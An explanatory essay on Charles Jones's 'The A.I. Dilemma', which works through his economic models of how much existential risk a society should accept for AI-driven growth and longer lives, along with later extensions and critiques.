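# Charles Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk"

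## The question Jones asked and the economics behind it

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. In the case Jones studies, artificial intelligence (AI) that works well raises growth from about 2% a year, the American average for the past 150 years, to 10%. Living standards double every 35 years at 2% growth and every seven years at 10%. But the same AI may kill every human, and Jones calls the probability of this "existential risk".

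Jones calls this the "Oppenheimer question" in a talk that the San Francisco Fed published as *Chad Jones* (2025). Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they calculated the chance and reported that it was very small. Jones wanted to know how small it had to be to justify going ahead.

The answer depends most on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, a gamble with a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking. Under other, equally standard assumptions, the acceptable risk drops to a few percent and stays low even if AI makes everyone infinitely rich. It rises to a quarter or more if AI also doubles life expectancy.

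### The paper and its author

Jones works on the theory of long-run growth. *Curriculum Vita* (Jones 2026) lists his publications on the subject going back to 1995, including a 2019 chapter on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. In this theory, growth comes from new ideas. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, which grows with the number of people searching for new ones. AI matters because machines might take over the search. In the kind of model Jones favours, 10% growth would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. Jones picks 10% as a high figure that gives AI the benefit of the doubt, not as a prediction.

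The paper went from first draft to journal in about twenty months. On 26 April 2023, jasoncrawford (2023), in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, reported on the forum LessWrong that a draft had just appeared. A month later Jones lectured on it at Markus' Academy, a Princeton series, and the lecture notes already contain both of the paper's models and the one-in-three result. He wrote a version for a September conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of American economists, and the NBER issued a lightly revised text as a working paper in November. Stanford's business school circulated another version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), in April 2024, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published the journal article, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, that December.

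### Why the benefit and the danger come together

Jones thinks growth and extinction risk may be linked. An AI that only helps office workers write faster will not raise growth to 10%, and it is hard to see how it could cause extinction. An AI that out-thinks human researchers might do both. "Maybe those two things go together," Jones remarked in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. This is a judgment, with no data or model behind it. If he is right, anyone who expects AI to transform the economy has to take the danger seriously too, while someone who expects little from AI faces no dilemma.

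In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones later argues that production is a chain of tasks in which the weakest link limits the whole. Growth takes off only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which may take decades. In slides for the same paper, he concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly". The danger could arrive well before the growth, because a single failure is enough to cause harm. For example, someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The 2023 models leave out this delay, since in them the higher growth starts as soon as society takes the risk.

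### Putting life and consumption on one scale

Jones compares extra consumption with the loss of all human life by using utility, economists' measure of wellbeing. Utility, written u(c), is the wellbeing a person gets in a year from consuming an amount c. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. A social planner, an imagined decision-maker, then chooses for everyone to maximise total expected welfare. To calculate it, the planner multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Because extinction counts as zero, a gamble that kills everyone with probability p and otherwise gives utility u has an expected utility of (1 − p) × u. The planner takes the gamble if this is more than the utility people already have.

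So the planner must know how far above zero people are now. Jones gets this from the value of a statistical life, the money figure implied by what people pay for small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Jones takes $10 million as the American figure for a 40-year-old with about 40 years left, which makes each year of life worth $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6.25 years of consumption, which Jones rounds to 6.

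A year of life is worth more than everything a person consumes in it because, in the $40,000 total, every purchase is counted at the value of the last and least important one. People spend the first few thousand dollars on food and shelter, for which they would pay far more than the price.

The 6 is a rough number and may be too low. The current version of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. With Jones's other two inputs unchanged, a year of life would be worth almost nine years of consumption. Consumption in dollars has also risen, however, so the true change is smaller. Dividing by 40 also treats all the remaining years alike. If people give later years less weight, they must value the present one at more than $250,000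 for the total to reach $10 million. Both corrections would make the planner more cautious.

### How fast consumption loses its value

The planner must also know how much better life gets as people grow richer. An extra thousand dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one, which economists call diminishing marginal utility (marginal utility is the wellbeing that one more unit of consumption adds). A single number, risk aversion (γ), determines how steeply it diminishes. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to half its previous level if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

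Jones uses the standard family of utility functions in which γ is the same at every level of income. Economists call it CRRA utility, for "constant relative risk aversion":

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), if γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

The second line is log utility. The constant ū is there to make life better than death. When γ is above 1, the term in c is negative, so without ū life would be worse than death at any level of consumption. In most of economics a constant like this has no effect, because it cancels out when people choose between levels of consumption. Here one of the outcomes is death, which has a utility of zero, so the constant determines how much there is to lose.

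Jones measures consumption so that today's American average is c = 1. Marginal utility at c = 1 is 1 for any γ, so a year of life worth six years of consumption has a utility of 6. This makes ū equal to 6 for log utility and 7 for γ = 2.

| Consumption | In dollars a year | Utility if γ = 1 (ū = 6) | Utility if γ = 2 (ū = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 80,000 | 6.69 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 400,000 | 8.30 | 6.9 |
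| Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 7 |

With log utility, each doubling of consumption adds 0.69, so utility can grow without limit. With γ = 2, the formula reduces to 7 − 1/c. The first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25, the next 0.125, and infinitely many doublings would add only 1 in total. An average American is already at 6 out of a possible 7. Utility is bounded in this way for any γ above 1, meaning it never exceeds the ceiling ū. With γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5, so at most 0.5 is left to gain.

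A simple gamble brings out the difference. Suppose AI would multiply everyone's consumption by ten, once and for all, and the alternative is to stay at today's level for ever. With log utility the planner accepts any extinction risk below 28%, because 72% of 8.30 is about 6. With γ = 2 the limit is 13%. Make the prize infinite instead of tenfold, and with γ = 2 the limit rises only to 14%, while with log utility the planner will run any risk short of certain death. (Jones's own cutoffs for a single gamble are different, because the society in that model would go on growing at 2% without AI and so has more to lose.)

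Jones works through values of 1, 2 and 3 for γ rather than estimating it. All three are familiar from research on saving and asset prices, where the choice among them matters much less than it does here. In the San Francisco talk, Jones took the log result as evidence about the utility function and concluded that "I'm not log utility at all". That is a reasonable way to use a model, but it means using a gut feeling about extinction to help choose γ, then using that γ to judge how much extinction risk to accept.

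Jones fits the utility curve at one point, the average American's consumption, and it also fails at low incomes. With γ = 2, utility falls to zero at one seventh of that consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less and plainly do not think they would be better off dead.

More recent work by Jones also casts doubt on the top of the scale. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) use growth in the value of a statistical life to infer how much better American lives have become. They find that lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas a fixed log or CRRA function gives roughly a doubling. The estimate is fragile, since an interest rate four percentage points higher turns it into a fall of more than half. But the reasoning bears directly on the ceiling, because Trammell and Jones describe utility in their slides as bounded for a fixed set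 of goods. Their example is the banker Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 because his enormous fortune could not buy a treatment that nobody had invented. An AI that speeds up invention would presumably supply new goods and not just more of the old ones, in which case a ceiling based on today's goods understates what people stand to gain.

### Why richer societies should buy more safety

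The ratio that Jones set at 6 for today's average American changes with income. Jones calls it v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is marginal utility. Dividing u(c) by it converts the wellbeing of a year of life into an amount of consumption, and dividing again by c expresses that amount in years of consumption. As people get richer, the top of the fraction rises because a year of life is more pleasant. The bottom is the value of a given percentage increase in consumption, which stays constant if γ is 1 and shrinks if γ is higher. So v(c) rises in both cases, meaning that richer people have more to lose by dying relative to what they gain from extra consumption, but it rises much faster when γ is higher. If consumption doubles, v(c) goes from 6 to 6.69 with log utility (γ = 1) and from 6 to 13 with γ = 2.

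Jones had been working with this idea for two decades. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, used it to explain why the share of American resources that goes to health care tripled between 1950 and 2000, from 5.2% to 15.4%. They ask whether people who grow older and richer gain more from "a third car, yet another television, more clothing" or from an extra year of life. Each further purchase within a year adds less utility than the last, while an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility. They project that the best share for health would probably pass 30% by the middle of this century.

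Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, extended the argument from spending to technology. Some inventions save lives and others threaten them, and Jones (2013), a summary with the same title, compares developing the second kind to Russian roulette. Nearly every new idea raises consumption, but occasionally one kills many people. A poor society should continue research, but a rich enough one may do best to stop it altogether, because more consumption is no longer worth the risk of disaster. If researchers can also choose to work on cures and safer machines, effort shifts towards saving lives and growth in ordinary consumption slows. Jones sees signs of such a shift in the United States, where the health-related share of research and development rose from around 7% in 1960 to more than 25% in 2006, though he calls the measures far from perfect.

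AI is a harder case for this theory than vaccines or nuclear plants were. Both the possible gain and the possible loss are far larger than anything in *Life and Growth*, and it is not obvious in advance which should weigh more.

Jones says the paper does not settle whether to stop AI. He writes that the answer depends on "parameters that we cannot precisely quantify", and the models are meant to show which of them matter and in which direction. He also names things the models omit, including spending on safety, which Jones (2025) addresses in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* One reader, commenting under *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, objected that with so many inputs unknown, the mathematics adds nothing that words could not say as well. This is fair for the direction of the effects, since it is obvious without equations that people who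 care less about further riches will risk less for them. The mathematics is more useful for the size of the effects. Economists move between γ = 1 and γ = 2 without much thought, and few would have guessed that the step could separate a one-in-three chance of extinction from a chance of a few percent.

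## How long to run a dangerous AI: growth, annual risk and the value of life

The one-in-three figure comes from the simpler of Jones's two models. An AI raises growth to g, say 10% a year, but each year it runs, it kills everyone with probability δ. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the wealth gained so far. The planner chooses only how many years, T, to run it.

### The rule for switching off

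If consumption per person starts at c0, it reaches c0·e^(gT) after T years, and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies further by assuming that all the growth and all the risk occur at once. Choosing T = 40 therefore means taking the total risk of running the AI for 40 years in a single moment. If humanity survives, consumption per person stays at the higher level forever.

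Each of N people gets utility u(c) every year. The planner discounts future wellbeing at a yearly rate ρ, so an endless stream of u(c) is worth u(c)/ρ today. Expected welfare is therefore

EU = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c0·e^(gT))

To find the best T, take the derivative with respect to T and set it to zero. One more year of running puts u(c) at risk with probability δ. It also raises consumption by g per cent, which adds g × u′(c) × c to utility. The two effects balance when

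δ × u(c) = g × u′(c) × c

Dividing both sides by u′(c) × c turns u(c) into v(c), the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

δ × v(c) = g, or v(c) = g/δ

The left side of δ × v(c) = g is the loss from running the AI for another year, and the right side is the gain. For the average American today v is 6, so with δ at 1% the loss is equivalent to 6% of consumption, while the gain is 10%, and the planner runs the AI. As people get richer, v(c) rises, and so does the loss. When v(c) reaches 10, the loss equals the gain and the planner switches the AI off. This threshold is g/δ, which Jones calls the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio.

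How long to run the AI depends on neither the population nor the discount rate. Doubling the population doubles the number who might die, but also the number who might get richer. Giving the future more weight makes extinction worse, but makes higher consumption better by the same proportion, because the survivors enjoy it in all those future years. So a planner who cares mostly about the next few decades would stop at the same point as one who cares about the next million years.

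### Forty years, four and a half, or none

With g = 10% and δ = 1%, the planner runs the AI until v(c) = 10. How long that takes depends on γ:

| γ | v(c), where c = 1 today | Consumption at switch-off | Years of running | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 55 times today's ($2.2 million a year) | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times ($63,000) | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times ($51,000) | 2.4 | 2% |

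With log utility, log c has to rise by 4 for v(c) to reach 10, which means consumption has to grow about 55-fold. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, v(c) rises linearly with consumption and reaches 10 after consumption grows by only 57%.

The 55-fold increase in consumption raises the log planner's expected utility only from 6 to 6.70, because the planner has a 67% chance of surviving to get a utility of 10. Stopping after 20 years would give 6.55, more than three quarters of the gain, with an 18% risk of extinction. The planner would still rather run the AI for 90 years, with a 59% risk of extinction, than not run it at all. Because expected utility is nearly flat around its peak, small changes in the assumptions change the best T a lot.

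If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the risk from running the AI for another year is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, while growth adds only 10%, so the planner never switches it on, whatever γ is. The planner switches the AI on only if δ is below g/v, which is 10% divided by 6, or 1.67% a year. This threshold doesn't depend on γ because Jones always sets v at 6 for today's average American, and γ affects only how fast v rises from there. In this model, risk aversion therefore determines how long to run the AI but not whether to start, which depends on growth, danger and the current value of life. If v is almost 9, as the newer official value of a statistical life implies, the threshold falls to 1.1%, and with δ at 1% the log planner runs the AI for 11 years instead of 40.

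Oddly, under log utility a safer AI also leads the planner to take more total risk, because the planner runs it for so much longer. At δ = 0.5%, the best running time is 140 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is 50%.

### Where the annual risk comes from

Jones calls the values of 1% and 2% "completely made up" and says the range of reasonable uncertainty surely includes both. So the model's answer could be 40 years or never, depending on which value is used.

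The objection that the mathematics adds little when its inputs are unknown is strongest here, because some of the inputs are matters of opinion. One is whether extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Jones's planner treats the two as equally bad. Jones replies that the models are only meant to show which inputs matter.

The reply is reasonable, and the switching point shows that the mathematics can help even when δ isn't known exactly. Someone who is sure that δ is below 0.5%, or above 5%, already knows whether to start. Someone torn between 1% and 2% does not, but the model still offers some guidance. A planner with log utility who thinks the two equally likely would run the AI for about seven and a half years. The model cannot determine the value of δ, which is the subject of most of the disagreement about AI risk.

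Jones's first model also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which may be wrong. If most of the danger comes when an AI first surpasses human abilities, running it for less time afterwards hardly reduces the risk. His second model covers that case.

### Growth without AI

In the first model, the economy doesn't grow when the AI is off, which favours running the AI. In a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Houlden extends the model so that consumption grows at 2% a year without AI and the risk is spread over the years in which the AI runs. With γ = 1.01, which is almost log utility, the best running time drops from 37 years to 15, and the total risk from 31% to 14%. With γ = 2 or 3, the planner no longer switches the AI on.

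Background growth also brings back the discount rate. For exactly log utility, if the economy grows at a rate g0 without AI, the planner stops when

v(c) = (g − g0)/δ − g0/ρ

The rule now counts only the growth the AI adds, which is 8 percentage points instead of 10. The last term accounts for the growth that would have happened without the AI, which extinction would also destroy. At a discount rate of 5%, this rule gives 16 years, close to Houlden's result. At 2% it gives 10 years, and at 1% the planner never runs the AI.

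When the alternative to AI is ordinary growth, the switching point also depends on γ, so risk aversion affects whether to start. With a discount rate of 2%, the switching point falls from 1.67% to 1.1% for log utility, 0.6% for γ = 2 and 0.4% for γ = 3. People who will be much richer even without AI benefit less from what it adds, and this effect is stronger when γ is higher.

Houlden finds that background growth affects how long to run the AI much less when AI growth is far above 10%. The 2% figure for growth without AI may also be too high. In the San Francisco Fed talk, Jones noted that new ideas are getting harder to find, and that AI may be just the latest big technology needed to keep growth from slowing. If growth without AI slowed to 1%, a planner with log utility and a 2% discount rate would run the AI for 25 years.

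### Weak links

Jones's later argument about weak links gives reason to doubt the 10% growth rate. He notes in his 2026 essay that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth has stayed near 2% (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2026).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the argument. In their model the economy needs every task, and more of one is a poor substitute for less of another. Suppose AI could do tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and do them infinitely well. Output would then rise by a factor of

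(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinite software would raise output by less than 1%. Infinitely productive cognitive work, at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth.

They then simulate what happens as automation spreads and speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computing, growth is near 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These estimates are still changing. In slides from May 2026, Jones puts growth in the fast case at 13% by 2040. So the first model's 10% growth is possible in this framework, but only if AI breaks sharply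 with history, and even then growth takes years to reach that rate.

This makes a large difference to the planner's decision. If AI raises growth to 5%, the switching point halves to 0.83% a year, and an AI with an annual risk of 1% should stay off, whatever the value of γ. At 2.5% growth the switching point is 0.42%, and subtracting the growth that would have happened without AI lowers it further.

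Jones argues in the same essay that the danger can come before the growth. Suppose an AI carries its 1% annual risk for ten years before it raises growth at all, and then delivers everything in the original model. The log planner would still accept, but barely, with an expected utility of 6.07 against 6 for declining. That planner would refuse if the wait were twelve years, and a planner with γ = 2 would refuse if it were only two.

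Princeton's summary of a talk on the Jones and Tonetti work gives a more hopeful interpretation of the delay. It suggests that if explosive growth is 75 years away, humanity may have time to deal with AI's existential risks. That argument holds only if the danger is equally slow to arrive.

People who expect faster automation reject the slow timetable. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It also forecasts that robots will match typical human workers at general labour around the end of the decade, after which the remaining weak links will be things like energy instead of people. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes the more technical criticism that innovation in the Jones and Tonetti model improves all tasks together, whereas companies have a strong incentive to aim it at the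 bottlenecks. The model also doesn't separately represent AI that improves AI, or digital workers whose numbers grow with investment.

These are real gaps, and a model fitted to decades of data that predate today's AI could easily miss a break in the trend. But Coey concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building them. Bayesian Investor's forecast depends on robots progressing as quickly as software has, and most of its evidence is about cognitive tasks.

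If growth reached 30%, the switching point would rise to 5% a year. At an annual risk of 1%, the log planner would run the AI for 80 years and accept a 55% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the planner would run it for five years and accept a 5% chance, barely more than the 4% it would accept at 10% growth. For this more cautious planner, the argument about automation mainly affects whether to start running the AI.

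### Who would gamble more

The planner applies one value of life and one γ to everybody, but Jones points out that people differ in both. Since v(c) is lower at low incomes, the highest annual risk worth starting with is higher there. At 10% growth, and with no growth otherwise, it comes to:

| Consumption a year | Switching point if γ = 1 | Switching point if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
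| $40,000 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Income hardly matters with log utility, but it matters a great deal with γ = 2. In that case, at an annual risk of 1%, someone on $80,000 would never switch the AI on, while someone on $20,000 would run it for eleven years and accept an 11% chance of extinction. SIEPR reports Jones's conclusion that poorer countries may be more willing than the United States to take the risk. But extinction would also kill everyone who had refused it. Poorer countries' willingness depends on AI raising their own consumption by 10% a year. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, poor people would face the same danger for a much smaller gain.

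Jones also suggests that the entrepreneurs who build AI "may not have the average person's risk tolerance" and so may gamble more. But in the model, their wealth should make them more cautious. A founder who spends $4 million a year and has a γ of 2 would refuse any annual risk above about 0.014%. With log utility, the limit would be 0.9%, still below the average person's. So a founder who wants to go ahead at a 1% annual risk must either have a γ below 1 or expect to gain more than 10% a year.

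The second explanation applies even to people with an ordinary tolerance for risk. Population cancels out of the rule, so a person with average consumption who cares about nobody else would make the same choice as the planner, as long as everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. But a founder whose fortune grows much faster than other people's incomes has a reason to keep the AI running after the planner would have switched it off.

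## A single gamble: infinite wealth, longer lives and future people

Jones's second model puts all the danger at the moment of adoption. Society adopts the AI once and for all, and with probability p everyone dies immediately. If people survive, the AI is safe forever. The planner has a single decision to make, and adopts the AI if

(1 − p) × (welfare with AI) > welfare without AI

The highest risk worth accepting, the risk cutoff p*, makes the two sides equal:

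p* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

In this model the economy grows at 2% a year even without AI. Each year the planner adds up the utility of everyone alive and discounts the total at the rate ρ. Because the population grows at b − m, where b is the birth rate and m is the mortality rate, the planner in effect discounts at ρ − b + m. In the November 2023 working paper, Jones sets m at 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and ρ − b at 1%, so the effective discount rate is 2%.

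### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

With γ = 2, a year's utility is 7 − 1/c. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a rate g, welfare per person alive today is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

The first term, 350, is the value of living at the utility ceiling forever. The second is what people lose because they haven't reached the ceiling yet. Without AI, this loss is 1/0.04, or 25, which leaves welfare of 325. With 10% growth, the loss is 1/0.12, or about 8.3, which leaves 341.7. A singularity, which in this paper means infinite consumption at once, removes the loss, so welfare is 350. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9% for fast growth and 1 − 325/350 = 7.1% for a singularity.

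Ordinary growth already delivers 93% of the welfare that infinite wealth would. For a singularity without longer lives, the formula splits into two factors:

p* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g0/r)

Here v is today's value of a year of life, g0 is growth without AI, and r is the effective discount rate. With γ = 2, the first factor is one seventh, which is the share of the ceiling that people today have not reached. The second factor is one half, because 2% growth would close much of that gap even without AI. With γ = 3, the factors are one thirteenth and one third, and the cutoff is 2.6%.

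The working paper's cutoffs are:

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or lower, the cutoff for a singularity is 100%, because infinite utility multiplied by any chance of survival is still infinite. Jones finds this "unappealing" and points out that much of economics uses values of γ above 1.

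But γ may lie between 1 and 2. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony puts people's measured risk aversion at around 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives cutoffs of 10% for fast growth and 17% for a singularity, about twice those for γ = 2.

### Longer lives

An AI that could raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves mortality to 0.5% a year, so people live 200 years on average. The effective discount rate falls to 1.5%, and with γ = 2 and 10% growth, welfare rises to 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458. The cutoff for acceptable existential risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

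Very little of this increase comes from wealth. If utility stayed constant at u, welfare would be u/0.02 without AI and u/0.015 with it, so the cutoff would be 1 − 0.015/0.02 = 25% for any u and γ. This is what Jones means by calling longer lives "in the same units" as extinction risk. A lecture summary from Markus Academy (2023) describes the choice as "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be 26%, more than five times the cutoff for an AI that only made people richer.

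For a cautious planner, the case for a risky AI is mostly medical, and it depends on a number that Jones chose as an illustration. He also assumes that if society declines the AI, mortality stays at 1% forever while consumption keeps growing. If ordinary medicine would also halve mortality, but 50 years later, the acceptable risk from longer lives alone would fall from 25% to 16%. If ordinary medicine made no progress but the AI took 20 years to deliver its cures, it would be 18%. Both risks are still large, and well above any that growth alone can justify when γ is 2 or 3.

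### Longer lives or more people

Caring more about the future has opposite effects depending on whether AI lengthens lives. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, which brings the effective discount rate without AI down to 0.55%. If AI brings a singularity but doesn't lengthen lives, the cutoff drops from 7.1% to 3.1% for γ = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% for γ = 3. As the effective rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff. Later generations would become rich without AI, so they gain almost nothing from its adoption, which might also prevent them from existing.

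But if AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises above 90% for every γ that Jones tries. The effective rate with AI is 0.05%, one eleventh of the rate without it, so longer lives alone give a cutoff of 1 − 1/11, or 91%. That figure depends on how close to zero Jones set the rate. If ρ − b were −0.4%, longer lives alone would give 83%.

These cutoffs are so high because of population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die each year, the population grows half a percentage point faster, forever. After 500 years, there are 12 times as many people as there would otherwise have been. The planner accepts a 90% risk of extinction mainly for the sake of these additional people.

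Jones anticipates the objection and offers a second example, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and each lives a fixed number of years. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population once, and a planner who does not discount the future accepts a risk of up to 50%. The second example removes the endless extra growth, but the gain still comes from a larger population.

The welfare equation contains births and deaths only as the difference b − m. If births fell by as much as deaths, population growth would not change and the effective discount rate would stay at 2%. Welfare with AI would be 341.7, as before, and the cutoff for γ = 2 would return to 4.9%. The model's planner therefore gives no credit for longer lives as such, and would rate a world in which people live for 200 years no higher than one in which twice as many people are born and live for 100.

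Few people think about their own lives that way. Someone who cares only about their own future and discounts it at 1% a year has the same 2% effective rate as Jones's planner (1% for discounting and 1% for the risk of death). For that person, the fall in the effective rate to 1.5% is a gain whatever happens to the birth rate, and it justifies a 25% risk even without extra consumption. Someone who does not discount their own future would accept a 50% risk, and someone who discounts it at 3% would accept 12.5%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares this kind of choice to risky surgery in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

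Jones later revised the model in this direction. According to Houlden's April 2024 description, the planner in the new version calculates each person's lifetime utility using an individual discount rate, then adds up the generations using a separate social discount rate. If individuals discount their own lives at 1%, an AI that brings a singularity and doubles life expectancy has a cutoff of 25%, and the model no longer gives the earlier result above 90%. When the planner treats generations equally, almost all the weight falls on people who would be close to the utility ceiling even at 2% growth, so the gain in consumption no longer affects the cutoff and only the gain in each person's lifespan does.

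The published results have changed accordingly. In the October 2025 talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) summarises the journal article as giving a cutoff of 2% or less for γ = 2 or 3, and 25% if AI halves mortality, even with no social discounting. The working paper's 4.9% is higher than the cutoff Jones now reports for growth alone, while the result for longer lives has hardly changed.

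### Digital minds and the far future

Harsimony takes population in the other direction. It seems odd, the post argues, that an AI could double lifespans and make everyone infinitely rich but leave the birth rate alone. The population could grow much faster still if it came to include digital copies of human minds, or if AI systems themselves had interests that mattered morally. Harsimony therefore replaces births and deaths with a single population growth rate, which AI raises from 1% to 2% a year, and compares four versions of the planner:

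| Version | Acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's original model | 30% |
| AI raises population growth | 52% |
| Same, with value rising with the logarithm of population | 36% |
| Same, with bounded value for population | 8% |

In the second version, under Jones's calibration, AI that raised population growth by two percentage points would lower the effective discount rate to zero. Welfare with AI would then be infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. A singularity has the same effect under log utility, but there the infinite welfare comes from consumption rather than from the number of people. A planner who faced several such choices in a row would almost certainly end up destroying humanity.

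The logarithm is meant to prevent this. Harsimony borrows it from the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and so rules out staking everything. But the post sets today's population to 1 to simplify the algebra, on the grounds that adding a constant to a utility function changes nothing. The constant matters here because the value of extinction is fixed at zero. The logarithm of 1 is also zero, so today's population starts with no value. The result therefore depends on the units used to count people, so the 36% deserves little weight.

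In the bounded version, harsimony finds that the acceptable risk stays at 8% however fast AI makes the population grow. Today's population is already so large that more people add almost no value, so nearly all the gain comes from infinite consumption, for which Jones's own cutoff at γ = 2 is 7.1%. The choice between 8% and 52% therefore depends on whether a world with many more people is much better. Philosophers have argued about that for decades, and data on saving or wages won't settle it.

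If digital minds outlived humanity and had good lives, someone who counts their welfare would assign human extinction a value above zero and accept a greater risk of it.

People who care about the far future object that a 2% effective discount rate gives it almost no weight. At that rate, the next hundred years account for 86% of the value of a constant stream of utility. Jones's low-discounting results address part of this objection. They support the objectors if utility is bounded and births adjust to longer lives, but not if utility is logarithmic. If 10% growth lasted forever, a planner with log utility who stopped discounting would accept an 80% risk of extinction, because the survivors' descendants would keep getting better off without limit. This result is as much an argument against assuming endless 10% growth as against log utility.

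### Is extinction worse than everyone dying?

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces a 10% chance of death either way. At the end of the working paper, Jones concedes that many people feel the two are not equivalent, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner give a reason for that feeling. They show that a purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish between the two risks, because either one ends that person's life, but a family that cares about its descendants does. If each member has a yearly chance m of dying, humanity has a yearly chance M of dying out, and the birth rate is b, the family discounts the future at m + M − b. When births replace deaths, m and b cancel, leaving only M. A family can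 lose members every year and continue indefinitely, but it cannot recover from extinction. The same algebra brought Jones's cutoff back to 4.9% when births fell in line with deaths.

The claim that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units" holds for someone thinking only of themselves and for a planner who wants as many people as possible, but not for someone whose main concern is that humanity, or their own family, should continue. Growiec and Prettner add that a higher risk of extinction makes the future less certain, which gives people less reason to invest in it, including in preventing extinction.

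Jones's model can easily include the extra badness of extinction. Suppose the planner considers extinction twice as bad as losing the 325 units of welfare that people would have had without AI. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff falls from 4.9% to 2.5%, or from 29% to 17% if AI also halves mortality. If extinction is ten times as bad, the two cutoffs are 0.5% and 4%. Someone who gives extinction much more weight should therefore refuse risks that Jones's planner would take, even for a doubled lifespan.

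### Cutoffs and estimates of the risk

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in return for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls this probability his "Faust parameter". His 2% is almost exactly Jones's cutoff for γ = 3 without longer lives, though the prize is knowledge instead of wealth. Aaronson separately estimates a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI will be a central cause of human extinction. He gives a similar or higher probability that it will help save humanity, and favours going ahead with extreme caution.

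Other people's estimates of the risk vary so much that they would lead Jones's planner to opposite decisions. The table compares some of them with the working paper's cutoffs for γ = 2 and 10% growth. The 5% estimate is the median from an expert survey that Jones cites in slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, and the rest come from the April 2026 version of Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

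| Who | Estimated risk | Adopt for growth alone (cutoff 4.9%)? | Adopt if AI also halves mortality (cutoff 29%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Below 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
| "Superforecasters" | 0.38% | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | About 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Median in expert survey | 5% | No, just | Yes |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | 10–20% | No | Yes |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | No | Yes |
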